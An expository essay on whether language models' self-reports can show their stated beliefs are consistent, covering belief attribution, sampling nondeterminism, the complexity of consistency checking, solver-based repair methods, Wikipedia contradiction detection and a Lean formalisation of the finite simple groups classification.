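# Whether language models' self-reports can establish the internal consistency of their stated beliefs

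## Stated beliefs, consistency and self-report

A large language model is a computer program that generates text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece. When used as a chat assistant, it answers questions about history, medicine, politics and itself, and its answers read as though someone held the views they express. A user who asks whether those views are consistent will get a fluent reply. An outsider can also test their consistency by comparing the model's answers to many related questions, or by examining the program's internal activity while it answers. Philosophers and computer scientists have long had reasons to doubt that any believer can tell by introspection whether its own beliefs are consistent, and experiments on language models now bear on those doubts.

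Several practices already depend on a model having a stable view to report. Tests for lying are the clearest case, because a lie contradicts what the speaker believes, so the tester must first know the belief. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, note that MASK, a benchmark for lying, is explicitly based on the premise that models have beliefs a tester can elicit. Forecasting also depends on a stable view, in this case a probability. Smolin and Wilder give the example of a model that puts the probability of an event at 60% and then turns down a bet on it at 2:1 odds. The bet gains two points if the event happens and loses one if it does not, so at the model's stated probability it gains an average of 0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 1 = 0.8 points. Risk aversion might explain the refusal, but if it does not, a user cannot tell whether to rely on the stated probability or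 the betting choice when making plans. Safety auditors also depend on stable views when they question a model before its release and expect the answers to hold in later conversations that no auditor will see.

### How a model produces an answer

The program's behaviour depends on its weights, billions of numbers that the developer sets by training. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes two phases of training. In pre-training, the developer adjusts the weights until the program is good at predicting how books, news articles, code and forum threads continue. In post-training, the developer adjusts them again using dialogues between a user and an "Assistant", reinforcing helpful and accurate replies. After that, the weights normally stay fixed, even during conversations.

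The context does change from one conversation to the next. It is the text the model is given when it answers, made up of the developer's instructions, the exchange so far and the question. The program cuts this text into tokens (words or parts of words), turns each token into a long list of numbers, and passes the lists through a stack of layers that change them. Researchers call these intermediate numbers activations. At every layer, an operation called attention also brings in information from earlier tokens. *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) gives the example of "Michael Jordan plays", where attention passes information about the player forward to the last word, making "basketball" a likely continuation. The program ends up with a probability for every token that could come next. It draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats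 the process.

Because of that random draw, the same question can get two answers. Suppose the model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.9 and "No" 0.1. Two people who ask in separate conversations will get opposite answers with probability 2 × 0.9 × 0.1, or 18%. At 0.99 and 0.01, the probability is about 2%. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) stresses that sensitivity to context does not explain such reversals, and that each token drawn constrains the ones after it. The paper's larger thesis is that the outputs have no meaning. If so, two outputs never strictly contradict each other, because neither asserts anything. But a test of consistency only requires that the outputs contradict each other when a user reads them as English, and they still can.

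Developers control the randomness with a setting called temperature. At zero the program always takes the most probable token, so repeated runs should match, but often they don't. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) attributes this to rounding. Computers round the result of each addition, so the order of the additions affects the total, and that order varies with how many other requests the server is handling. The AI company ran the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero on a large Qwen model and got 80 different texts. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave the physicist's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City", which are consistent because Queens is part of New York City. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) reports that these rounding differences matter for tokens with a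 probability between about 0.2 and 0.8 and hardly at all near 0 or 1. When a model is close to evenly split between two answers, rounding alone can therefore change which one it gives.

### Who holds the beliefs

A stated belief is a claim that a model asserts, or gives a probability for, when asked. The term does not assume consciousness or understanding. *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (Geng, Chen et al., 2025) defines it as a response *y* to a question *x* about what the model believes, drawn from the distribution p(*y* | *x*). When a context *c* precedes the question, the response is drawn from p(*y* | *x*, *c*), which may be quite different.

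One can also take the distribution itself as the belief, instead of a single draw from it. Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are Language Models Rational?*, do so to define a model's credence, or strength of belief, in a proposition *p*. They ask "Is it the case that *p*?", add up the probabilities of all the ways of assenting, as(*p*), and of all the ways of dissenting, ds(*p*), and set

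cr(*p*) = as(*p*) / (as(*p*) + ds(*p*)).

Hofweber and colleagues calculate a model's credence by dividing the probability it gives to assent by the total it gives to assent and dissent, so a model that puts 0.6 on "yes", 0.2 on "no" and the rest on evasions gets a credence of 0.75. They don't count "I am quite sure that *p*" as an assent, because it adds a comment on the model's own state to the plain claim, and the two may not match. They also warn that the formula fails for a model that lies. Smolin and Wilder treat each answer as a noisy reading of a hidden degree of belief. Whether anything inside the program counts as a belief is a separate question with its own standards.

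A belief set is all the stated beliefs of one believer, so its contents are undefined until someone specifies the believer and the contexts in which it answers. In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, the philosopher David Chalmers attributes "quasi-beliefs" to virtual entities tied to the thread of a conversation, rather than to the model itself, meaning the weights. According to Beckmann and Butlin, he rejects the weights because their behaviour varies too much across contexts to fit any one coherent description. The hardware is also a poor candidate, since one conversation may pass through servers in New York, Texas and California, while a single chip serves many conversations at once.

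Beckmann and Butlin accept most of this but disagree with Chalmers about what happens when a company switches models in the middle of a conversation. Chalmers holds that the thread continues. They answer that the new model inherits only the transcript and has to build its own activations from it. For example, when a Claude model is asked to follow a line ending in "grab it", it activates a representation of "rabbit" before it writes the next line. A replacement that took over after the words "His hunger" might well end the line on "habit" instead. So they prefer the virtual instance, which is one set of weights running on one conversation. The philosopher Jonathan Birch thinks that even within a conversation, too little connects one step of the computation to the next for any lasting believer to exist.

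The beliefs may instead belong to a character. Marks and colleagues compare a language model to an author and the Assistant to a character in the author's story. They think it is risky to attribute beliefs to the program, but as sensible to attribute them to the Assistant as to any character in a novel. They are unsure how much of an assistant's behaviour this account explains. A small experiment by Beckmann and Butlin gives it some support. They took a conversation that had led the model Qwen 3 32B to present itself as a conscious being. They left the text unchanged and edited only the stored activations from the model's own earlier turns, pushing them towards the ordinary assistant character. When asked "who are you?" ten times, the unedited model always called itself a "ghost in the machine", while the edited model always called itself a "language model". The experiment used only one model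 and one conversation, but since the text was the same in both conditions, the text alone does not determine which character answers.

What counts as a contradiction depends on what holds the beliefs. Suppose a model answers "yes" to a question in one conversation and "no" to the same question in another. If the weights hold the beliefs, one believer has contradicted itself, but if each conversation has its own believer, two believers disagree and neither has contradicted itself. If characters hold the beliefs, there is a contradiction only if the same character answered both times. What a model writes while playing Charles Darwin does not count among the assistant's beliefs. An experimenter who asks each question in a fresh conversation and pools the answers is assuming that they all come from one believer, usually without saying so.

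Experiments suggest that the choice makes a large practical difference. Geng and colleagues recorded models' answers, let the models debate, read or do research, and then asked again. GPT-5 changed 54.7% of its stated beliefs on moral dilemmas and safety questions after ten rounds of debate, and Grok 4 changed 27.2% of its stated beliefs on political questions after reading texts from the opposing side. Random sampling could account for some of these changes. But on the political questions GPT-5 changed 13.5% of its answers after reading and only 1.7% after web research, so chance alone would flip no more than roughly 1.7% of its answers there. Smolin and Wilder had two models write several separate stretches of reasoning about one case, then asked for a probability several times after each stretch. About half of the variation in the probabilities was associated with which stretch the model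 had written. A model's weights therefore determine only part of what it will state, and much of the rest depends on the course of the particular conversation.

### Consistency, coherence and truth

A set of statements is consistent if all of them could be true together. In *Evaluating Language Model Character Traits*, Ward, Yang and colleagues (2024) tested models on triples such as "Birds have wings", "A blackbird is a bird" and "Blackbirds have wings". A model that accepts the first two statements and denies the last has an inconsistent belief set, but a test that compares answers only in pairs would miss the inconsistency, because any two of the three answers could both be true.

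Probabilistic coherence is the corresponding requirement that stated probabilities obey the rules of probability. Hofweber and colleagues give the example of someone who believes that the chance of rain is 90% and the chance of no rain is 60%, when the two should add up to 100%. Anyone who paid 90 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it rains, and 60 cents for one worth $1 if it doesn't, would spend $1.50 to collect exactly $1. The credence formula above doesn't guarantee coherence, because it takes the credence in *p* from one question and the credence in not-*p* from another, without requiring them to add up to 1.

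Philosophers typically take coherence to require relations of explanation and inductive support among beliefs as well as consistency, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentism in Epistemology*. Its example of a consistent set that isn't coherent is "Joan is sitting", "2+2=4" and "tomorrow is Wednesday". These beliefs don't conflict, but none of them supports another, so the set is neither coherent nor incoherent.

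None of these properties is the same as truth. A person who believed "I am a coffee cup", "I am not a human", "I am in the kitchen cupboard" and "I weigh 7 ounces" would have consistent beliefs, all of them false. True statements never contradict one another, so an inconsistent set contains at least one falsehood, but the contradiction alone does not show which statement or statements to give up. People also dispute whether a model trained on contradictory text should be consistent at all.

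A model can give the same answers every time and still contradict itself, though researchers often use "consistency" to mean only that answers repeat. Ward and colleagues count a model as "consistently" showing a trait when its score varies little from sample to sample. By that measure, a model that always said all birds have wings and always denied that blackbirds do would be perfectly consistent.

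### Kinds of evidence, and what "establish" can mean

A self-report is a model's statement about its own states, beliefs or behaviour, such as "I try not to contradict myself". It counts as introspection only if the state it describes caused the report and the report is accurate for that reason. A model could instead produce the same sentence because its training text often describes assistants that way, and the sentence could still be true by luck. Self-reports would be especially valuable if models had privileged access, meaning information about their own states that an outsider with the same text and no more computing power could not get.

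To check a model's consistency, a tester asks it related questions, as Ward and colleagues did, and sees whether the answers contradict each other, without relying on what the model reports about itself. Asking the questions in separate contexts matters because the model may otherwise fit each answer to the earlier ones.

The remaining approach reads activations with a probe, a small classifier. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) gave the model Gemma 3 yes/no questions with the answers already filled in, and trained a probe to tell from the activations which answers were factual. Because the tester supplies the answers, a probe can also examine claims that the model would never have volunteered. However, it is still unclear whose beliefs the probe measures. When Lampinen and colleagues replayed a conversation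 about machine consciousness that another model had written, the readings for basic science questions stayed roughly the same, but those for questions such as "Do you experience qualia?" (conscious experiences) reversed, with answers first classed as non-factual now classed as factual.

Asking whether this evidence can "establish" something about consistency combines three tasks that differ greatly in difficulty. The easiest is to show a contradiction. The tester presents a few of a model's statements that cannot all be true, and anyone can check them. Evidence that others can verify quickly is called a certificate. The tester still has to show that the statements belong to one believer, and should repeat the questions in case the contradiction came from a single unlikely sampled answer.

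To estimate how often a model contradicts itself, a tester needs a defined pool of questions and a scoring rule, and the resulting rate applies only to that pool and rule. Ward and colleagues, for instance, scored only the triples in which a model accepted both premises, so a model that rejected a premise could not fail on that triple. Even a test that finds no contradictions does not rule them out. If 300 checks drawn at random from a pool turn up none, the tester can be 95% confident that the rate in the pool is below about 1%, but a pool of a million possible checks could still contain nearly ten thousand contradictions.

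Passing many checks does not show that a set of beliefs is free of contradictions unless the checks cover every combination of statements that might conflict. For a small set, a quicker method is to describe one possible situation in which every statement is true. For the four false beliefs above, that situation could be a seven-ounce cup in a kitchen cupboard. A model will state beliefs on any topic a user raises, so the description would have to cover all of them at once. A model that replies only "my beliefs are consistent" is making a claim about all of these beliefs without providing such a description.

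## How hard it is to check a set of statements for contradictions

A person can check a small set of statements by hand. Song, Son and Lee (2025), in *Introducing Verification Task of Set Consistency with Set-Consistency Energy Networks*, give the example of three sentences about a train: it arrives at 8 or at 9, it does not arrive at 8, and it does not arrive at 9. The sentences are built from two elementary statements, "it arrives at 8" and "it arrives at 9". Each can be true or false, so a truth table has four rows, one for each combination. The second sentence is false in the two rows where the train arrives at 8, the third is false in the row where it arrives only at 9, and the first is false in the row where it arrives at neither time. No row makes all three sentences true, so the set is inconsistent.

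This method never gives a wrong answer, but every new elementary statement doubles the number of rows. In 1984 the philosopher Christopher Cherniak calculated how long it would take to check one person's beliefs this way, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts. Suppose those beliefs are built from 138 elementary statements, each of which could be true or false regardless of the others. The truth table has 2^138 rows, or about 3.5 × 10^41. Cherniak imagined a machine that checks each row in the time light takes to cross a proton. A proton is about 1.7 × 10^-15 metres across and light travels 3 × 10^8 metres per second, so each row takes about 5.7 × 10^-24 seconds. The whole table takes about 2 × 10^18 seconds, or roughly 60 billion years. This is more than four times the age of the universe and consistent with the encyclopedia's figure of "more than twenty billion" years.

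A language model will state beliefs about far more than 138 matters, and faster hardware would barely help to check them this way. The same machine would finish a truth table for 77 elementary statements in under a second, but one for 102 would take just under a year. Making the machine a thousand times faster would add only about ten statements to what it could finish in a given time.

### Faster methods and their limits

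Truth tables are about the worst way to check for contradictions, though. In the train example, "it does not arrive at 8" settles one elementary statement immediately. The first sentence then forces the train to arrive at 9, which contradicts the third, so there is no need to write out a table. Programs called satisfiability solvers, or SAT solvers, work like this on a large scale. They fix whatever must be true, follow the consequences, and try out a value for another elementary statement when nothing more is forced. If that value leads to a contradiction, they store the combination of values that caused it so that they don't try it again. Engineers run these programs on circuit designs and timetables with many thousands of elementary statements, sometimes millions, and often get an answer quickly. Arkoudas and Batzoglou (2026), in *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs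 Under Minimal Formalism*, left satisfiability out of their reasoning benchmark because a model could easily pass the work to a solver.

Practical cases are often easy because they split into parts. Suppose Cherniak's 138 elementary statements fall into six topics of 23, and no belief connects two topics. A tester can then check each topic separately, and even plain truth tables need only 6 × 2^23 rows, about 50 million, which a laptop can check in seconds. But a single belief linking two topics could force the tester to consider 46 elementary statements together, which takes about 70 trillion rows.

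No known method is fast on every set. Stephen Cook and Leonid Levin proved in the early 1970s that satisfiability is "NP-complete", as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computational Complexity Theory* explains. NP is, roughly, the class of yes-or-no problems where anyone can quickly verify a "yes" given the right evidence. "Quickly" means the number of steps grows like a fixed power of the problem's length, such as its square or cube, rather than exponentially. A fast method for an NP-complete problem would give one for every problem in NP, including many planning and routing problems that people have tried to solve quickly for decades. Most researchers therefore believe no such method exists, but nobody has proved it.

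If they are right, every solver will take impractically long on some sets of statements, though not necessarily on most sets or on any particular one. Cherniak's calculation therefore shows that one method of checking beliefs is hopeless, but a given believer's beliefs may still be checkable by another method. Worst-case hardness means that nobody can guarantee in advance that a check will finish in a practical amount of time. A model's stated beliefs might be easy to check, but it is hard to know because nobody has written them all out in logic.

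### Certificates

Users have to trust a program's answer of "consistent" unless it comes with a certificate. In propositional logic, the logic of "and", "or", "not" and "if", the certificate for a consistent set is one row of the truth table that makes every statement true. For 138 elementary statements, it is a list of 138 entries, each "true" or "false". Anyone can quickly check, one belief at a time, that the list makes every belief true, although finding the list might take a very long time.

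An inconsistent set has no such row, so a certificate of inconsistency has to rule out every row. Often a short argument is enough. The three train sentences contradict each other, so any set that includes them is inconsistent, however large it is. But for some inconsistent sets, there may be no short argument. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists this as an open question and says that most researchers expect such sets to exist.

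Some other problems have short certificates for both answers. For example, the number 7 shows that 91 has a divisor between 2 and 10. The factorisation 91 = 7 × 13 shows that 91 has no divisor between 2 and 6, because both factors are primes larger than 6 and 91 has no other prime factors. Nobody knows of a similar short certificate that works for all inconsistent sets of statements.

The contradictions that testers find in language models usually involve only two or three statements, so the certificate for each one is very short. A certificate of consistency is much shorter than a truth table with 2^138 rows, but for a chatbot it would have to cover every topic a user might raise.

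Many ordinary beliefs also need a richer logic, such as first-order logic, which can express claims about all birds ("Birds have wings") and relations between two people ("Ann is older than Ben"). Kurt Gödel proved around 1930 that every inconsistent set in first-order logic has a finite proof of a contradiction, so a program that works through all possible proofs will eventually find one. But Alonzo Church and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can decide, for every set, whether it is consistent.

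These results imply that no procedure can confirm every consistent set. If there were one, a tester could run it alongside the search for a contradiction. One of the two would always finish, so the tester could decide every case, which Church and Turing showed to be impossible. So a tester whose search has run for a year without finding a contradiction can't tell whether the set is consistent or the proof of a contradiction is very long.

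Checking for contradictions is hard partly because some consistent sets of statements describe only infinite situations. Suppose everyone has someone older than them, nobody is older than themselves, and if one person is older than a second and the second is older than a third, the first is older than the third. No finite group of people fits, because it would have an oldest member. The whole numbers fit if "larger" replaces "older", so the statements are consistent, but nobody could list the situation person by person. This difficulty goes away when the statements concern a fixed, finite list of people or things, because the tester can replace each statement about "everyone" with one statement for each person on the list and go back to propositional logic.

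### Why checking small groups is not enough

Comparing statements two at a time can miss a contradiction, as in the blackbird example, and so can comparing larger groups. In another example, Ann, Ben and Cal are each in one of a house's two rooms. The statements are "Ann and Ben are in different rooms", "Ben and Cal are in different rooms" and "Cal and Ann are in different rooms". Any two of these can be true together if the person named in both is alone in one room and the other two people are in the other. All three can't be true together, because if Ann and Cal are both in a different room from Ben, they are in the same room.

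He, Kirschbaum and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *Global Consistency Repair for Natural-Language Claim Sets*, prove a general version of this. For any number N of at least three, there is a set of N(N − 1)/2 statements in which every pair is consistent but the whole set is not. Their proof uses graph colouring, but the same argument works with people and rooms. Suppose there are N people and N − 1 rooms, and for each pair of people there is a statement that they are in different rooms. Any two of these statements can be true together using only two rooms, and there are at least two because N is at least three. If the statements share a person, that person goes in one room and the other two people go in the second. If they share nobody, each pair is split between the two rooms. The whole set is inconsistent because it would require N rooms, and there are only N − 1.

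With ten people and nine rooms there are 45 statements. Checking larger groups of statements doesn't help much, because if any one of the 45 is removed, the two people it was about can share a room and the rest are consistent. The puzzle is also a well-known hard case for solvers. When it is written in propositional logic, the basic form of the most common solvers needs a number of steps that grows exponentially with N, even though a person who counts the rooms sees the contradiction immediately.

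A set of statements can be contradictory even if every smaller subset of it is consistent. For example, suppose there are 26 people, A to Z, and the statements are "A is older than B", "B is older than C" and so on up to "Y is older than Z", followed by "Z is older than A". These can't all be true, because A would have to be older than A. But removing any one statement makes the rest consistent. Without "M is older than N", for instance, the other 25 are true if N is the oldest, followed by O and the rest down to Z, then A, B and so on down to M. A tester could check all 67,108,863 smaller subsets (counting the empty one) and still miss the contradiction. A tester who checked larger groups would miss the contradiction in a long enough cycle.

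He and colleagues also describe a case in which the consistency of the whole set depends on every statement. It is equivalent to people sitting in a circle and each voting yes or no. For each pair of neighbours, there is one statement, either that they vote the same way or that they vote differently. The vote has to switch an even number of times around the circle to end up where it started, so the statements are consistent only if the number of "differently" statements is even. Changing any one statement from "the same way" to "differently" therefore changes whether the set is consistent. They connect this to research showing that transformers, the type of program behind most language models, have trouble learning such odd-or-even functions reliably, but add that those results do not set a strict limit on what a language model can judge.

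Comparing statements in pairs can also produce false alarms. Ten statements make 45 pairs. If a checker wrongly reports a contradiction in 5% of consistent pairs, and its errors are independent, it will report at least one in about 90% of consistent sets of ten. Song and colleagues saw something like this when they tested GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, on sets of statements, both pair by pair and all at once. They used macro-F1, which averages scores for the consistent and inconsistent sets. A perfect score is 1, and always answering "inconsistent" gets 0.42. On question-and-answer sets about objects in pictures, GPT-4o scored 0.57 when it compared pairs and 0.93 when it read the whole set. Every contradiction in those sets lay within a single pair, so the low score can't be due to contradictions that only appear in larger groups. On sets of sentences where some contradictions needed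 three statements, it scored 0.49 with pairs and 0.71 with the whole set.

Reading the whole set is clearly better, but 0.71 is not good for sets this small. Song and colleagues also trained a much smaller model for the task. It scored 0.98 on the harder sets after training on sets of the same kind, but 0.43 after training only on the picture questions, about what it would get by always answering "inconsistent". It had apparently learned to recognise one style of contradiction, and a good score on one kind of set did not predict its performance on another.

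### What a random sample can rule out

If checking everything is impractical, a tester can check a random sample. Suppose a model has asserted 10,000 statements, and a tester checks 1,000 random pairs of them and finds no contradiction. If a fraction *p* of all pairs were contradictory, the chance of a clean sample would be about (1 − *p*)^1000, which is 5% when *p* is about 0.003. The tester can therefore be 95% confident that no more than about 0.3% of the pairs contradict each other.

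The 10,000 statements form about 50 million pairs (10,000 × 9,999 / 2), so a limit of 0.3% still allows about 150,000 contradictions. To lower the limit to 1,000, the tester would need a sample of about 150,000 pairs with no contradictions. If only one pair were contradictory, the tester would have to check 95% of all pairs, or 47.5 million, to have a 95% chance of finding it. That would still leave the 167 billion groups of three unchecked, and the age cycle shows that some contradictions appear only in far larger groups.

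Checking random pairs also wastes effort because most pairs are unrelated. Suppose the 10,000 statements cover 1,000 topics, with ten statements on each. Only 45,000 of the 50 million pairs are then on the same topic, so a random sample of 1,000 would contain about one such pair. A tester would do better to draw all 1,000 from the same-topic pairs. If the tester found no contradictions in that sample, there would probably be at most about 135 among all 45,000 same-topic pairs. The sample would not cover contradictions between topics, such as a date in a biography that conflicts with a date in the history of a war.

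### Finding a contradiction and removing it

Knowing that a large set of statements is inconsistent isn't much use without knowing which statements are responsible. QXR, a method from He and colleagues, is designed to remove the contradictions while keeping as many statements as possible. It uses a language model to judge whether a given group of statements is consistent.

The judge first checks the whole set. If the judge finds it inconsistent, QXR looks for a minimal conflict, an inconsistent group of statements that becomes consistent when any one of them is removed. It does this by repeatedly splitting the set in two. If one half is inconsistent on its own, the search can continue inside that half. If both halves are consistent, the conflict must include statements from each. In the age cycle, for example, the 13 statements that begin with A to M are consistent, and so are the 13 that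 begin with N to Z. QXR then narrows down one half while keeping the other as background, and does the same for the other half. Once it has a minimal conflict, it deletes one of the conflicting statements and the judge checks the remaining set. The process repeats until the judge finds no inconsistency. If QXR has found several conflicts at once, it looks for a small number of deletions that breaks all of them.

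This can save many questions when the conflicts are small. Comparing every pair in a set of thirty statements takes 435 questions. The number of questions QXR needs to find a conflict grows in proportion to the conflict's size times the logarithm of the set's size. He and colleagues also prove a lower limit for any such method. If exactly one of the 435 pairs is contradictory, finding it takes at least nine yes-or-no questions in the worst case, since eight answers can distinguish only 256 possibilities. The age cycle allows no such saving, because its smallest conflict is the whole set.

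They tested QXR on sets of roughly 30 claims with planted contradictions and compared it with asking a model directly for the largest consistent subset. On claims from VitaminC, a fact-checking collection based on Wikipedia edits, Claude Opus 4.6 kept only 57% of the claims it should have kept when asked directly, compared with 97% using QXR. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved from 62% to 96%. On a second collection, FEVER, Opus 4.6 kept 98% when asked directly and 96% with QXR. All the planted conflicts in VitaminC were between pairs of claims, so those results show that QXR is good at locating small contradictions, but not how well it handles the larger ones that He and colleagues' theorem is about.

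QXR also stops when a language model judges the remaining statements to be consistent, which doesn't prove that they are. He and colleagues prove that the result is consistent if the model never makes a mistake. If it does make mistakes, they prove only that QXR has broken every conflict it found.

### From sentences to logic

A SAT solver could replace the unreliable judge, but someone or something must first translate the statements from English into logic. Salla, Amancherla and Saravanan (2026), in *Quantifying Cross-Query Contradictions in Multi-Query LLM Reasoning*, tested this combination. They wrote 390 "case files", short sets of facts and rules about matters such as scheduling and access control, and asked models roughly five related questions about each. For each question, the model had to say whether a statement followed from the file, contradicted it, or was left open. After each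 answer, the same model wrote in logical notation what the answer committed it to, and a solver tested whether that commitment was consistent with the case file and all earlier commitments.

In one of their examples, a model answers that two meetings can overlap. Later it answers that the room's capacity is respected for all overlaps, although this overlap would exceed the capacity. Each answer may look reasonable on its own, but the solver detects the contradiction and returns a group of conflicting commitments. The model can then revise its latest answer or, if necessary, an earlier one. Here it would change its answer about the overlap to "unknown".

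When the answers of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese open-weight model, were checked against each other, the share of question sets with consistent answers rose from 0.56 to 0.94. That was the best result among the five models tested in depth, whose average rose from 0.52 to 0.91. DeepSeek-R1's accuracy on individual questions also rose slightly, from 0.80 to 0.85, and the process took about one and a half times as long as plain answering. Asking the model each question 20 times and taking the majority answer gave the highest accuracy, 0.86, but only 0.63 of the sets were consistent, and it took nearly three times as long as plain answering. Making individual answers more reliable therefore improved consistency much less than checking the answers against each other.

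The rise to 0.94 is less impressive than it looks because the repair method optimised what the score measures. A set counts as consistent if the solver can satisfy all the translated commitments, and the method revises the answers until the solver can do so. A model could also avoid contradictions by always answering "unknown", which commits it to nothing. Salla and colleagues found that the share of "unknown" answers hardly changed, which, along with the slight gain in accuracy, suggests that the repairs were mostly real improvements. But the score measures the consistency of the translated commitments, so it applies to the English answers only if the translations are right.

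Two annotators examined a sample of the translations and judged between 91% and 95% of them correct, depending on the type of case. If each translation has a 93% chance of being right and the errors are independent, all five translations in a set are right only about 70% of the time. For 138 statements the chance would be about 1 in 22,000. The errors in the sample included missing parts, irrelevant extra variables and one confusion over whether a statement was affirmed or denied. Salla and colleagues report that in all of these cases the system returned "unknown" rather than wrongly passing a set as consistent. This safeguard is sensible but covers only the failures the system can detect. A solver cannot detect that a translation means something different from the original sentence if the translation is valid logic.

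The errors that are easiest to miss involve facts that people leave unstated. *Empowering LLMs with Logical Reasoning* (Cheng, Li and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the field, gives the example of a rule that a person who reads a book gains knowledge, together with the fact that Harry read *Walden*. People conclude that Harry gained knowledge, but a solver can't unless the translation also includes that Harry is a person and *Walden* is a book.

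Leaving out such background can make a contradiction disappear. If someone translates the 26 statements of the age cycle without adding how "older than" works, the solver will treat them as unrelated elementary statements. It will report that the set is consistent and supply a certificate, a list on which all 26 are true. That certificate is valid for the formulas, but it doesn't show that the original sentences are consistent. Translation can also create contradictions that the original statements don't have. If a model outputs "it is raining" on Monday and "it isn't raining" on Tuesday, and the translation drops the days, the solver will find a conflict between two compatible statements.

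Mathematicians who write their theorems in a formal language from the start avoid most of these problems, because the formulas are the statements being tested. Encyclopaedia articles and chatbot answers are written in ordinary sentences that must first be translated into formulas, so a solver's verdict on them can be no more reliable than the translation. In Salla and colleagues' system, the model being tested does the translation. The check therefore still relies on a kind of self-report, the model's own account of what its answers commit it to.

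## Contradictions in large bodies of text and in models trained on them

Language models learn most of what they can state from text that nobody has checked for contradictions. Even Wikipedia, which developers commonly use for training and which is more carefully edited than much of this text, contradicts itself. Its article on the architect Oscar Niemeyer listed his collaborator Lúcio Costa's age in 1936 as 29, but Costa's own article listed his birth date as 27 February 1902, which would make him 34 for most of that year. An editor would have to read both articles to notice the contradiction, because neither looks wrong on its own.

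### Contradictions in Wikipedia

Semnani, Burapacheep and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models*, estimated how common such conflicts are. They used a language model to split articles into short statements that each give one piece of information, such as "Lúcio Costa was 29 years old in 1936". Their system, CLAIRE, then searched Wikipedia for anything that contradicted these statements.

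CLAIRE is a language model with a search tool. It retrieves passages related to the statement, which avoids most of the wasted effort of comparing random pairs. It judges whether any of the passages conflict with the statement and uses what it has read to choose the next search. In the main tests it could take ten steps and retrieve 15 passages per search. It can also look up how two people with the same name differ, or ask for an explanation of a technical term. It then scores, from 0 to 1, how likely the statement is to be inconsistent with the rest of Wikipedia, and a person makes the final decision.

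Semnani and colleagues used CLAIRE to check 700 randomly chosen statements from English Wikipedia for contradictions. It flagged 44, and people confirmed that 23 of these, or 3.3% of the sample, conflicted with something else in the encyclopedia. The margin of error is 1.7 percentage points at 99% confidence, which would mean between about 38 million and 122 million such statements across the whole encyclopedia.

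They describe 3.3% as a lower bound, because the count leaves out any contradictions that CLAIRE missed among the other 656 statements. But the sample could by chance have contained more contradictions than usual, so the evidence strictly supports a lower bound of about 1.6%. The figure counts inconsistent statements rather than contradictions, so if one wrong birth date conflicts with ten correct ages, all eleven statements count. It excludes errors that nothing else in Wikipedia contradicts, as well as conflicts between language editions.

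The rate also depends on what people count as a contradiction. One article dated the first decipherable Egyptian sentence to the 28th century BC. Another said it was on a seal from the tomb of Seth-Peribsen, from the "28th or 27th century BC". A third dated a seal from that tomb to about 2690 BC, in the 27th century. Semnani and colleagues counted the first statement as inconsistent, although neither of the other two contradicts it alone. A more lenient judge might accept "about 2690" as close enough to the 28th century, which ended in 2701 BC. Semnani and colleagues were more lenient about two articles that converted a five-cent subway fare from 1904 to $2 and $1.70 in modern money, because the $2 figure might be rounded. Such decisions matter because more than half of the contradictions they collected were about numbers, and 42% of those were off by only one unit.

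To test whether CLAIRE helps people, the researchers recruited eight experienced Wikipedia editors. Each spent half an hour looking for contradictions in one article with CLAIRE, and half an hour on another article with any other tools they liked, including search engines and chatbots. The editors found 64.7% more contradictions per hour with CLAIRE, and seven of the eight felt more confident with it. This is a large gain, but from a small sample, and the researchers had chosen articles they knew contained several contradictions. Editors might gain less on an ordinary article, which may contain none.

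CLAIRE is much less reliable when no person checks its output. Semnani and colleagues tested it on WikiCollide, a collection of 955 statements that people had labelled, 331 of them as inconsistent. On the half reserved for testing, CLAIRE scored a randomly chosen inconsistent statement higher than a randomly chosen consistent one 75.1% of the time, compared with 73.0% for a simpler system that searched once and judged once. Guessing would give 50%. CLAIRE's reported accuracy scores imply that it caught about 168 of the 196 inconsistent statements but also flagged about 119 of the 282 consistent ones. It sometimes confused people who shared a name, or treated "Alice believes Earth is flat" as contradicting "Bob believes Earth is round".

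False alarms were much rarer in the random sample, at 21 out of 677, because WikiCollide contains mostly statements that a simpler detector had already flagged as suspicious. The share of contradictions that CLAIRE misses is harder to estimate because the people who labelled WikiCollide worked from evidence CLAIRE had gathered. If it failed to find a conflicting passage, they would probably have labelled the statement consistent.

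### A corpus that a computer has checked

Mathematicians now have large bodies of text in which a computer has checked every step. In October 2026 the company Axiom Math announced a computer-checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups. A group is a collection of transformations, such as the 24 rotations that leave a cube looking the same. The classification lists all the finite simple groups, which are the building blocks of all finite groups. About 100 mathematicians wrote the original proof, which fills roughly 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles. *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (Axiom, 2026) describes how the company's staff directed dozens of AI agents, which rewrote the proof in 24 days as 43.1 million lines of Lean code.

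Lean is a programming language for writing definitions, theorems and proofs. Its central component, the kernel, accepts a step only if it follows by fixed rules from the axioms, the definitions and what the kernel has already accepted. The classification contains 2.05 million definitions, theorems and other declarations, which form about two trillion pairs, but nobody had to check each pair for contradictions. All the theorems follow from the same few axioms, so they are true in any situation that makes the axioms true. If the axioms are consistent, the theorems are too, however many there are. Lean doesn't check that the axioms are consistent, but mathematicians have only a few of them to examine.

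The work exposed many errors in the original articles. Most were minor, such as typos, mistakes in tables and missing assumptions, but Axiom also lists 34 noteworthy departures from the published record. The most substantial concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem, a true theorem whose published proof was wrong, as Cook (2026) notes in *The Unbalanced Group Theorem*. Cureton, Ilin and colleagues report in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean* that they took a different route around the problem. A search for contradictions between published theorems would not have found this error, because a true theorem with a bad proof doesn't contradict anything. Lean found it because its kernel requires a justification for every step.

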